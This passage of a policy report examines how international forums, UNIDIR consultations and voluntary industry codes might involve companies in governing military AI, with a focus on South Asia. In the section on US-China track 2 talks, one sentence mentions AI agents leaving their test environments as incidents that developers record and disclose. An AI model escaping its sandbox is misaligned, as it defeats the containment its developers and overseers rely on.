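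UNIDIR held its meeting for West Asia and the Middle East in Islamabad on 17 and 18 June, five weeks after the ceasefire. Afina reports that several states from that region were deeply worried about AI and nuclear weapons. Participants in the wider consultations said that recent events in South Asia had shown how conventional fighting, accelerated partly by AI, could lead towards nuclear use. States also said that the lack of mutual trust there made confidence-building measures more important. India and Pakistan already exchange lists of nuclear sites every January and warn each other before ballistic missile tests, but they have no comparable measures for AI. A company in either country that wanted one would have no obvious office to ask.

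Pakistan's deputy prime minister spoke at a UN Security Council briefing on AI and international security in September 2026, according to Radio Pakistan's *DPM reaffirms Pakistan’s commitment to international cooperation on AI* (2026). Pakistan's diplomats therefore take positions on military AI in New York, but the council that oversees the country's AI policy has no seat for the foreign ministry.

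### Distrust in West Asia, thin expertise in Latin America

Participants in the Islamabad meeting told UNIDIR that outsiders should see states as the main players in their region, because government agencies do much of the research there. They said trust was lacking between states and between governments and companies, partly because the large technology firms that sell to both civilians and armies are becoming richer and more powerful.

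Across the five consultations, participants also feared that a company would sell the same product to their enemies. The Pentagon objected that Anthropic would not sell without conditions, but a smaller state may worry more about a supplier that will sell to anyone. Participants suggested contract clauses to prevent such sales, but accepted that these would not suit every case. The clauses would be difficult to enforce for software, because a company could give a rival state a slightly altered model and the first buyer might never find out. The first buyer would also have to pay more, since the company would want compensation for the customers it gave up.

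Participants also doubted whether developers know enough about the law of armed conflict, which binds the states they sell to. Military lawyers could share this knowledge with developers in regular talks. At present, developers and states often settle contracts in peacetime, before anyone knows how the armed forces will use the system.

Participants saw a different difficulty in Latin America and the Caribbean, which in their view lacks both an established body of expertise and a network linking its engineers, lawyers, companies and officials. Some governments mainly consult their own defence colleges, which is understandable where few other people know the subject, but colleges that train officers are unlikely to challenge a ministry as strongly as outsiders would.

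The region's armed forces also do different work. Several states pointed out that they have no wars with their neighbours and that their soldiers mostly build infrastructure, respond to disasters and do similar work. Some objected to calling greater lethality an "opportunity". Rules that suit these states might concern border surveillance or the fight against organised crime, where police and soldiers use the same software. A consultation copied from Europe or the United States could easily focus on the wrong systems.

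UNIDIR's summary is good evidence of what officials and experts worry about, but it cannot show how common each problem is. It does not name the speakers, and the people who attend such meetings already care about the subject.

### Remedies that governments and donors have tried

#### A neutral convener

Where officials and companies distrust each other, someone else can host the talks. Malawi's National Action Group, created in 2001, had a secretariat with representatives of the government, companies and a donor. In Kenya, a policy research institute hosted discussions and also supplied the evidence for them. World Bank staff recommended professors, accountants and lawyers, whom both sides often see as neutral.

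The evidence for this is mostly the judgement of people who ran such programmes. They also reported that the main weakness of relying on a convener is that it needs money from somewhere. In Zambia, donors gave a business forum so much that it lost touch with its members and began to answer to the donors. Similarly, several World Bank staff advised against putting the Bank's name on a dialogue, because local people came to see it as a foreign service and did not take it over.

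At the meetings in Islamabad, a non-profit brought together startups, lawyers and rights groups, but it could not make the government reply. For military AI, the convener would also need people with security clearances, and the ministry that grants clearances could refuse anyone it disliked. A university might be the best compromise in India or Pakistan, if its research does not depend on defence money.

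#### One lead office

A single office can collect the views of different ministries and give companies one answer. Some IFC forums had a unit inside government to do this. States told UNIDIR that committees drawn from several ministries and a single contact point for training programmes had worked well, although they were judging their own practice.

The presidential councils are the best test of whether authority alone is enough, because they gave the lead role to the most powerful person available. The contrast between Uganda and Ghana suggests that it is not. Even in Uganda, the government struggled to carry out what the council decided. For military AI, a lead office is useful only if the defence ministry has to answer its questions. The Pakistan Digital Authority now has a mandate to supervise AI, but the government did not mention the armed forces in its announcement.

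#### Narrow first topics

World Bank staff advised starting with problems that officials can fix quickly and locally, such as potholes, rubbish collection or business registration. Success then gives each side a reason to believe the other. In Ukraine, according to CIPE, a local dialogue led the city of Krasnodon to open a single office for permits.

Hetherington reports that dialogue confined to one industry carries a greater risk of collusion, because a few firms can more easily agree with officials on favours for themselves. Military AI already has few suppliers, so dialogue on a narrow topic would need participants from outside the industry.

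A sensible first topic might be a common format for reporting faults in drones that the armed forces use for disaster relief. These drones resemble combat drones, their failures are less secret, and the same format could later cover targeting. Participants might be satisfied with this first success and never move on to targeting, so it would help to set a date for that discussion at the start.

#### Published minutes

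Staff who had worked in fragile states thought the most effective way to hold participants accountable was to publish minutes and publicly track promised reforms. This is again opinion rather than a comparison of dialogues with and without minutes, but these measures take so little effort that weak evidence may be enough to justify them. Staff were more cautious about letting journalists attend, because people speak less freely in front of them, particularly in a country such as Myanmar, where the press had only recently emerged from censorship.

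A defence ministry could publish the participants, topics and decisions of its consultations and withhold the technical details. Even this partial disclosure would address much of the Digital Rights Foundation's complaint about Pakistan's policy, and it would show whether the same two companies attended every meeting.

When a government publishes a summary of its consultations on military AI, rival states will read it too. Indian officials would study a Pakistani summary for hints about new weapons, and some would assume it was propaganda. But if the summary recorded that Pakistan's air force had agreed to keep a human decision in every strike, and named the office responsible for checking, India could ask about that specific promise through the channels the two armies already use.

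## Can international forums bring companies into rule-making among rival states?

International forums already bring company staff together with officials and experts from rival states. But companies can only advise there, and most of the leading military powers have avoided firm commitments. The most useful work so far covers what a government should demand from its AI suppliers, because a government can act on that without waiting for its rivals.

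Four forums matter most for military AI. The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) bring together governments, companies and researchers. All UN member states discuss the subject in the General Assembly. A UN expert group works on autonomous weapons under an existing treaty. The Roundtable for AI, Security and Ethics (RAISE), which UNIDIR started with Microsoft, is a smaller advisory body.

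| Forum | Who decides | How companies take part | What it can produce |
|---|---|---|---|
| REAIM summits | Each government, by endorsing or not | Attend, speak and show products | Non-binding declarations |
| UN General Assembly | All member states, by vote | Could send written views in 2025 | Resolutions, reports, informal talks |
| UN expert group on autonomous weapons | Treaty members, by consensus | Mostly through their own governments | Possibly a binding protocol |
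| RAISE | Nobody; it only advises | As members, alongside academics and officials | Advice and shared priorities |

### The REAIM summits

The Netherlands and South Korea started REAIM with a summit in The Hague in February 2023. Seoul hosted the second in 2024, and A Coruña, Spain, hosted the third in February 2026. Only governments endorse each summit's document, which is not binding.

Support for these documents has fallen. RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from a Singapore research school, counts more than 50 endorsing states in 2023 and more than 60 in 2024. In A Coruña, 35 of the 85 states attending signed on the day, according to The Straits Times' *US, China opt out of joint declaration on use of AI in military*. Others have joined since, and Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) lists 45. They include Pakistan, Britain,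 France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Ukraine, but not the United States, China, India or Russia. The United States had endorsed both earlier documents and China had endorsed the 2023 one, so this is the first that neither has endorsed.

The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said governments faced a "prisoner's dilemma" because they want responsible restrictions but don't want to limit themselves more than their adversaries do. This dilemma probably explains some of the big military powers' absences. Tension between the United States and its European allies also made some countries hesitant to sign anything jointly.

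Afina found in the 2025 consultations that other governments stayed out of the earlier documents for different reasons. Some had no national policy on military AI to compare the text with. A few first saw the 2024 text at the summit. Several Latin American states objected to its reference to nuclear weapons because they thought it might legitimise those weapons. Many governments would rather negotiate at the UN, where the procedure is clearer. Brazil, Mexico and New Zealand are missing from Spain's list, but they are unlikely to oppose limits. Løvold (2026), in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*, reports that in October they and four other states proposed negotiating a new protocol on autonomous weapons.

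Companies have little to do under REAIM's 2026 document, *Pathways to Action*. Its signatories invite companies to think early about how people will interact with military AI, and ask governments to tell their industries about REAIM's principles. They also call on future REAIM hosts to work with industry on practical guidance. The document does not require anyone to report on whether any of this happens.

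An expert commission that the Netherlands set up had recommended a permanent mechanism for dialogue, but the signatories left it out of the text they signed. RSIS thinks states were wary of paying for another standing body. The third summit ended without a plan for a fourth, which gives companies less reason to be candid.

Pakistan's endorsement could still be useful at home by giving a Pakistani drone company, for example, grounds to ask which official coordinates the government's work on responsible military AI. The signatories encourage governments to name such an official, a role that Pakistan's civilian AI policy does not include.

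### The General Assembly

The Netherlands and South Korea also took military AI to the UN. In December 2024 the General Assembly adopted Resolution 79/239, its first specifically on the subject. Afina and Mannsperger explain in *Benchmark I* that the resolution covers much more than autonomous weapons, including intelligence, logistics and cyber operations. The Assembly also asked for the views of states and other interested parties, so a company could submit its arguments to the UN without its government's approval. The Secretary-General issued a report on military AI in June 2025.

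A second resolution, 80/58, called for a three-day informal exchange in Geneva in June 2026. UNIDIR planned a conference, open to companies, for 18 and 19 June, adjacent to the exchange.

Every member state has a vote in the General Assembly, including the many that expect to buy military AI from abroad. But its resolutions on military AI are not binding, and the states with the most at stake can vote against them. In 2025, every nuclear-armed state voted against or abstained on a separate resolution about AI and nuclear weapons, according to RSIS.

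### What the November decision on autonomous weapons leaves open

The expert group on autonomous weapons works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty restricting weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. Separate protocols cover particular types, such as mines and blinding lasers. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) points out that someone who activates an autonomous weapon may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where. The laws of war already apply to these weapons, but states disagree about whether to add specific bans and restrictions.

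In September 2026 the expert group agreed on elements of a possible text, but not on whether it should be binding. The seven states that Løvold describes then proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027, with a draft protocol due that year. In October, 163 states in a General Assembly committee backed a call to negotiate an instrument.

The treaty's members met in Geneva in November. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that a majority wanted a binding agreement, but the United States and Russia opposed one. Some delegations also objected to the word "negotiate", so the conference gave the experts two years to "develop" an instrument instead.

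After the decision, the experts still have to settle which weapons to ban and which only to regulate. They will also recommend whether the result should be a binding protocol, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Even if they recommend one, the treaty's members decide by consensus, so a single state could block it. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint statement with two other campaign groups, blames years of stalemate largely on states that have used the consensus rule this way.

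The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a significant achievement and said a binding treaty was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross called the outcome a missed opportunity. Both may be right, since the decision gives the experts a text to write but postpones the argument that has delayed them for years.

Company engineers could help with part of this work. The Red Cross wants a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects are unpredictable, but someone has to define "unpredictable" in a way that testers can measure, and developers hold much of the test data. But engineers usually attend such talks as advisers to national delegations, which speak for governments. A company that wants tighter limits than its own government does, as Anthropic did in 2026, would have trouble saying so there.

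### What buyers wanted from their suppliers

To prepare for the A Coruña summit, the Netherlands, South Korea and Spain held five regional consultations between May and December 2025, in Seoul, Geneva, Islamabad, Nairobi and New York. France, Kenya and Pakistan were partners, and UNIDIR ran the discussions. The United States and Canada joined the European meeting. Most of the sessions were for governments, but people from companies, universities and civil society participated in parts of each meeting.

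One of the parts they shared was a tabletop exercise. Participants played officials in a country facing an escalating conflict, with two months to buy three AI systems:

- **Electronic warfare:** a system that disrupts the enemy's radio, infrared and radar signals.
- **Drone swarm:** stealthy uncrewed vehicles that navigate by themselves and track smuggled goods.
- **Decision support:** an upgrade to battle-management software that helps commanders decide, among other things, whether to use force.

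UNIDIR gave participants a list of ten assurances that a buyer might seek, and each person picked three for each system. The options included regular legal or performance reviews, independent third-party audits, and full access to the supplier's training data and test records. They also included a supplier's duty to keep the system reliable and disclose flaws it found after the sale, and digital forensics, which are technical methods for reconstructing what a system did. Random voting would have given each option about 10% of the votes.

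| Region | Electronic warfare | Drone swarm | Decision support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | Supplier's records (20.7%) | Reliability (22.7%) | Reliability (20.9%) |
| Asia-Pacific | Performance reviews, reliability (18.9% each) | Reliability (23.9%) | Disclosure of flaws (20%) |
| Europe and North America | Legal reviews (23.3%) | Reliability (18.8%) | Digital forensics (19.4%) |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Reliability (29.2%) | Legal reviews (25%) | Legal reviews (18.5%) |
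| West Asia and the Middle East | Supplier's records, digital forensics (18.2% each) | Reliability (22.7%) | Legal reviews (17.6%) |

Reliability came first in four of the five regions for drone swarms, but in only one for decision support. Legal reviews averaged about 17% of the votes for decision support and 13% for the other two systems. Participants explained that decision-support software can directly affect whom an army attacks, so its mistakes are more likely to be unlawful.

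Few voters chose independent audits. For decision support, audits got 16.1% of the votes in Europe and North America but 1.1% in Asia-Pacific. Participants worried about confidentiality, and some suggested that another government agency or a parliamentary body could do the reviews. In September 2026, American companies promised independent assessments of their models, but many foreign defence ministries might not want such assessments for the systems they buy.

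The least popular option, at no more than 4.5% in any region, was a backdoor that would let the supplier monitor a system for new weaknesses after the sale. Anthropic could not check whether customers respected its usage policies, and companies that want to do so can therefore expect little help from buyers.

Many participants also wanted to take over all maintenance from the supplier, though they admitted that their countries lacked the people to maintain advanced systems. Such a government might insist on control in the contract and still need the company's help. It would be better for it to pay for training its own engineers as part of the purchase.

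Few people voted. The Latin American shares for electronic warfare are all multiples of 1/24, and each person had three votes, so probably only eight people voted. The winning 29.2% would be seven votes. By the same reasoning, about ten people voted on this system in Geneva and about 45 in Nairobi. UNIDIR treats the results as indicative, not as the position of any region.

After the purchase, participants in four of the regions had to deal with an AI system that caused unintended harm, first while working as instructed and then because it malfunctioned. They wanted contracts to specify in advance who would be liable. Otherwise, a buyer in a poorer country might have no legal way to pursue a foreign supplier.

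#### No authoritative guidance for companies

Participants said a major challenge was the lack of an authoritative framework explaining to companies how to apply international law and the principles of responsible AI. Companies have to use their own judgement, so their benchmarks differ. Large technology companies often have some policy on matters such as privacy and responsible use, but specialist defence firms may not.

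Suppose two companies sell target-recognition software to the same ministry. One tests it on images of ambulances and civilian trucks because its lawyers have read the rules on protecting civilians, while the other tests only whether it finds tanks. Both can honestly report 95% accuracy even though they measured different things, so a ministry with few engineers could easily buy the worse product.

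### A voluntary code for the industry

At the A Coruña summit, UNIDIR and the UN human rights office launched a project to fill this gap. UNIDIR's *Framework of Responsible Industry Behaviour for AI in the Military Domain* will consist of voluntary principles and practical guidelines, which would give companies a common baseline and governments guidance on responsible buying. The named contributors are Microsoft, Hitachi America and the Japan Defense Technology Foundation, and others have chosen to stay anonymous.

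Before the launch, the two UN bodies met privately with company representatives under the Chatham House rule, which lets participants repeat what was said but not reveal who said it. According to UNIDIR (2026), they discussed how customers might misuse the technology, where testing falls short and whether a framework would be useful at all.

The launch only started the drafting of the guidelines. UNIDIR called the framework "proposed", asked for more collaborators and gave no completion date. Contributing does not imply endorsement or create any binding commitment, so a company can help write the guidelines and then ignore them. The named contributors do not include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, xAI or Palantir, the companies whose work for the US military has drawn the most attention.

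Even so, the guidelines could become legally binding through purchasing contracts. If the final text says that suppliers should disclose flaws they discover after a sale, a defence ministry can copy that sentence into its contracts, and a supplier that kept quiet about a flaw would then be in breach. India and Pakistan could each do this without any agreement between them. A shared text would also help small buyers bargain, because a company would find it harder to refuse a clause that its competitors had helped to write.

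The danger is that governments treat the guidelines as the most they can ask for. A voluntary code will probably settle near what most companies already do and is unlikely to contain limits on use. That would matter little if governments set those limits elsewhere, but few currently do.

### Unofficial talks between Americans and Chinese

Diplomats call unofficial talks between experts *track 2* dialogue. The participants do not negotiate for their governments, so they can explore an idea without committing anyone to it. The Brookings Institution, an American think tank, and the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University in Beijing have run a track 2 dialogue on AI and international security since October 2019.

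Participants in the 2025 consultations praised this dialogue for showing how narrow, specific steps can build trust. As an example of an easy first step, they cited an official agreement from November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The unofficial talks had been running for five years by then, but that doesn't prove they led to the agreement. The promise also required little of either side, since neither had an obvious reason to give that decision to AI.

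Afina and Mannsperger summarise a Chinese perspective from UNIDIR's 2025 conference that treats lack of trust as the central problem in governing AI. In this view, Beijing sees export controls as an attempt to contain China's development. American officials could reply that they introduced the controls partly because they did not trust China with the technology. This is another security dilemma, and unofficial talks can at least make both sides aware of it.

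RAISE is the closest thing to a standing forum that combines Chinese experts with an American AI company. UNIDIR's *RAISE* names 26 members, including two Microsoft directors and Xiao Qian, the deputy director of the Tsinghua research centre that runs a dialogue with Brookings, an American think tank. Other members work at Russia's Diplomatic Academy and at think tanks in India and Pakistan, so the members come from several pairs of rival states. None of the named members works for a Chinese company, OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, but some members have chosen not to be listed.

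Companies may have good reasons to stay away from these forums. An American engineer might need an export licence to explain to Chinese counterparts how a model fails, and politicians at home could attack the engineer's company for it. Chinese companies have a duty to help state security organs, so foreigners would assume they passed on anything they heard.

Some subjects avoid most of these problems. Developers in both countries could compare how they record incidents in which an AI agent leaves its test environment, without revealing how they trained the agent. They already disclose some of these incidents publicly, and neither government gains if the other side's agents escape. Talks on targeting software would be much harder to arrange.

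### Does company money compromise a forum?

Microsoft is unusually prominent in UNIDIR's work on military AI. It helped to launch RAISE and, alongside seven European governments, supports the programme that produced the report on the consultations. The report thanks Michael Karimian, one of the two Microsoft directors in RAISE, among those who gave support, reviews and suggestions. It concludes that putting principles into practice requires structured engagement with industry, a finding that favours Microsoft's interest in being consulted.

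UNIDIR discloses all of this, and nothing suggests that Microsoft dictated the findings. The report also records participants' complaints about the power and profit motive of large technology companies. Spain and South Korea, which paid for the study, also had an interest in its findings, because both have hosted REAIM summits and the study gives a favourable account of REAIM.

A more serious concern is which questions a forum takes up. In the tabletop exercise, participants could choose how to check a system, but the scenario already included its purchase. None of the ten options limited what the army could do with the system. That is a natural design for an exercise about procurement, and the organisers may never have considered anything else. But a forum that needs companies to keep attending has a reason to prefer subjects they are comfortable with.

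The argument for including companies is that rules written without the people who build the systems will not work in practice. The Dutch navy's Goalkeeper gun shows how easily a drafter could go wrong. It can target incoming missiles largely by itself, but it uses an optimisation algorithm that Dutch officials do not count as AI. A rule about "AI weapons" would therefore not cover it, while a ban on every weapon that picks its own targets would outlaw a defence that sailors have relied on for almost 25 years.

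Still, a Dutch defence ministry official gave this example at UNIDIR's conference and didn't need a company there to do so. Governments know their older systems well, but they know much less about decision-support software built on a commercial model, because the developer holds the training data and test results. The argument for including companies is strong for those systems. Chemical manufacturers gave this kind of technical help with the Chemical Weapons Convention.

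Moral and legal questions can go to different forums from technical ones. States should use the treaty talks, where companies have no vote, to decide whether a machine may choose a human target, which is mostly a moral and legal question. RAISE or the industry framework is a sensible place to work out how to test that a machine can tell an ambulance from a troop carrier, since that is mostly a technical problem. Some cases involve both kinds of question. Under the Red Cross's proposed ban on unpredictable weapons, for example, whether a weapon is legal would depend on how its predictability is tested. In such cases, the treaty's experts could ask companies for written evidence and publish as much of it as secrecy allows, so that engineers without a contract at stake can challenge it.
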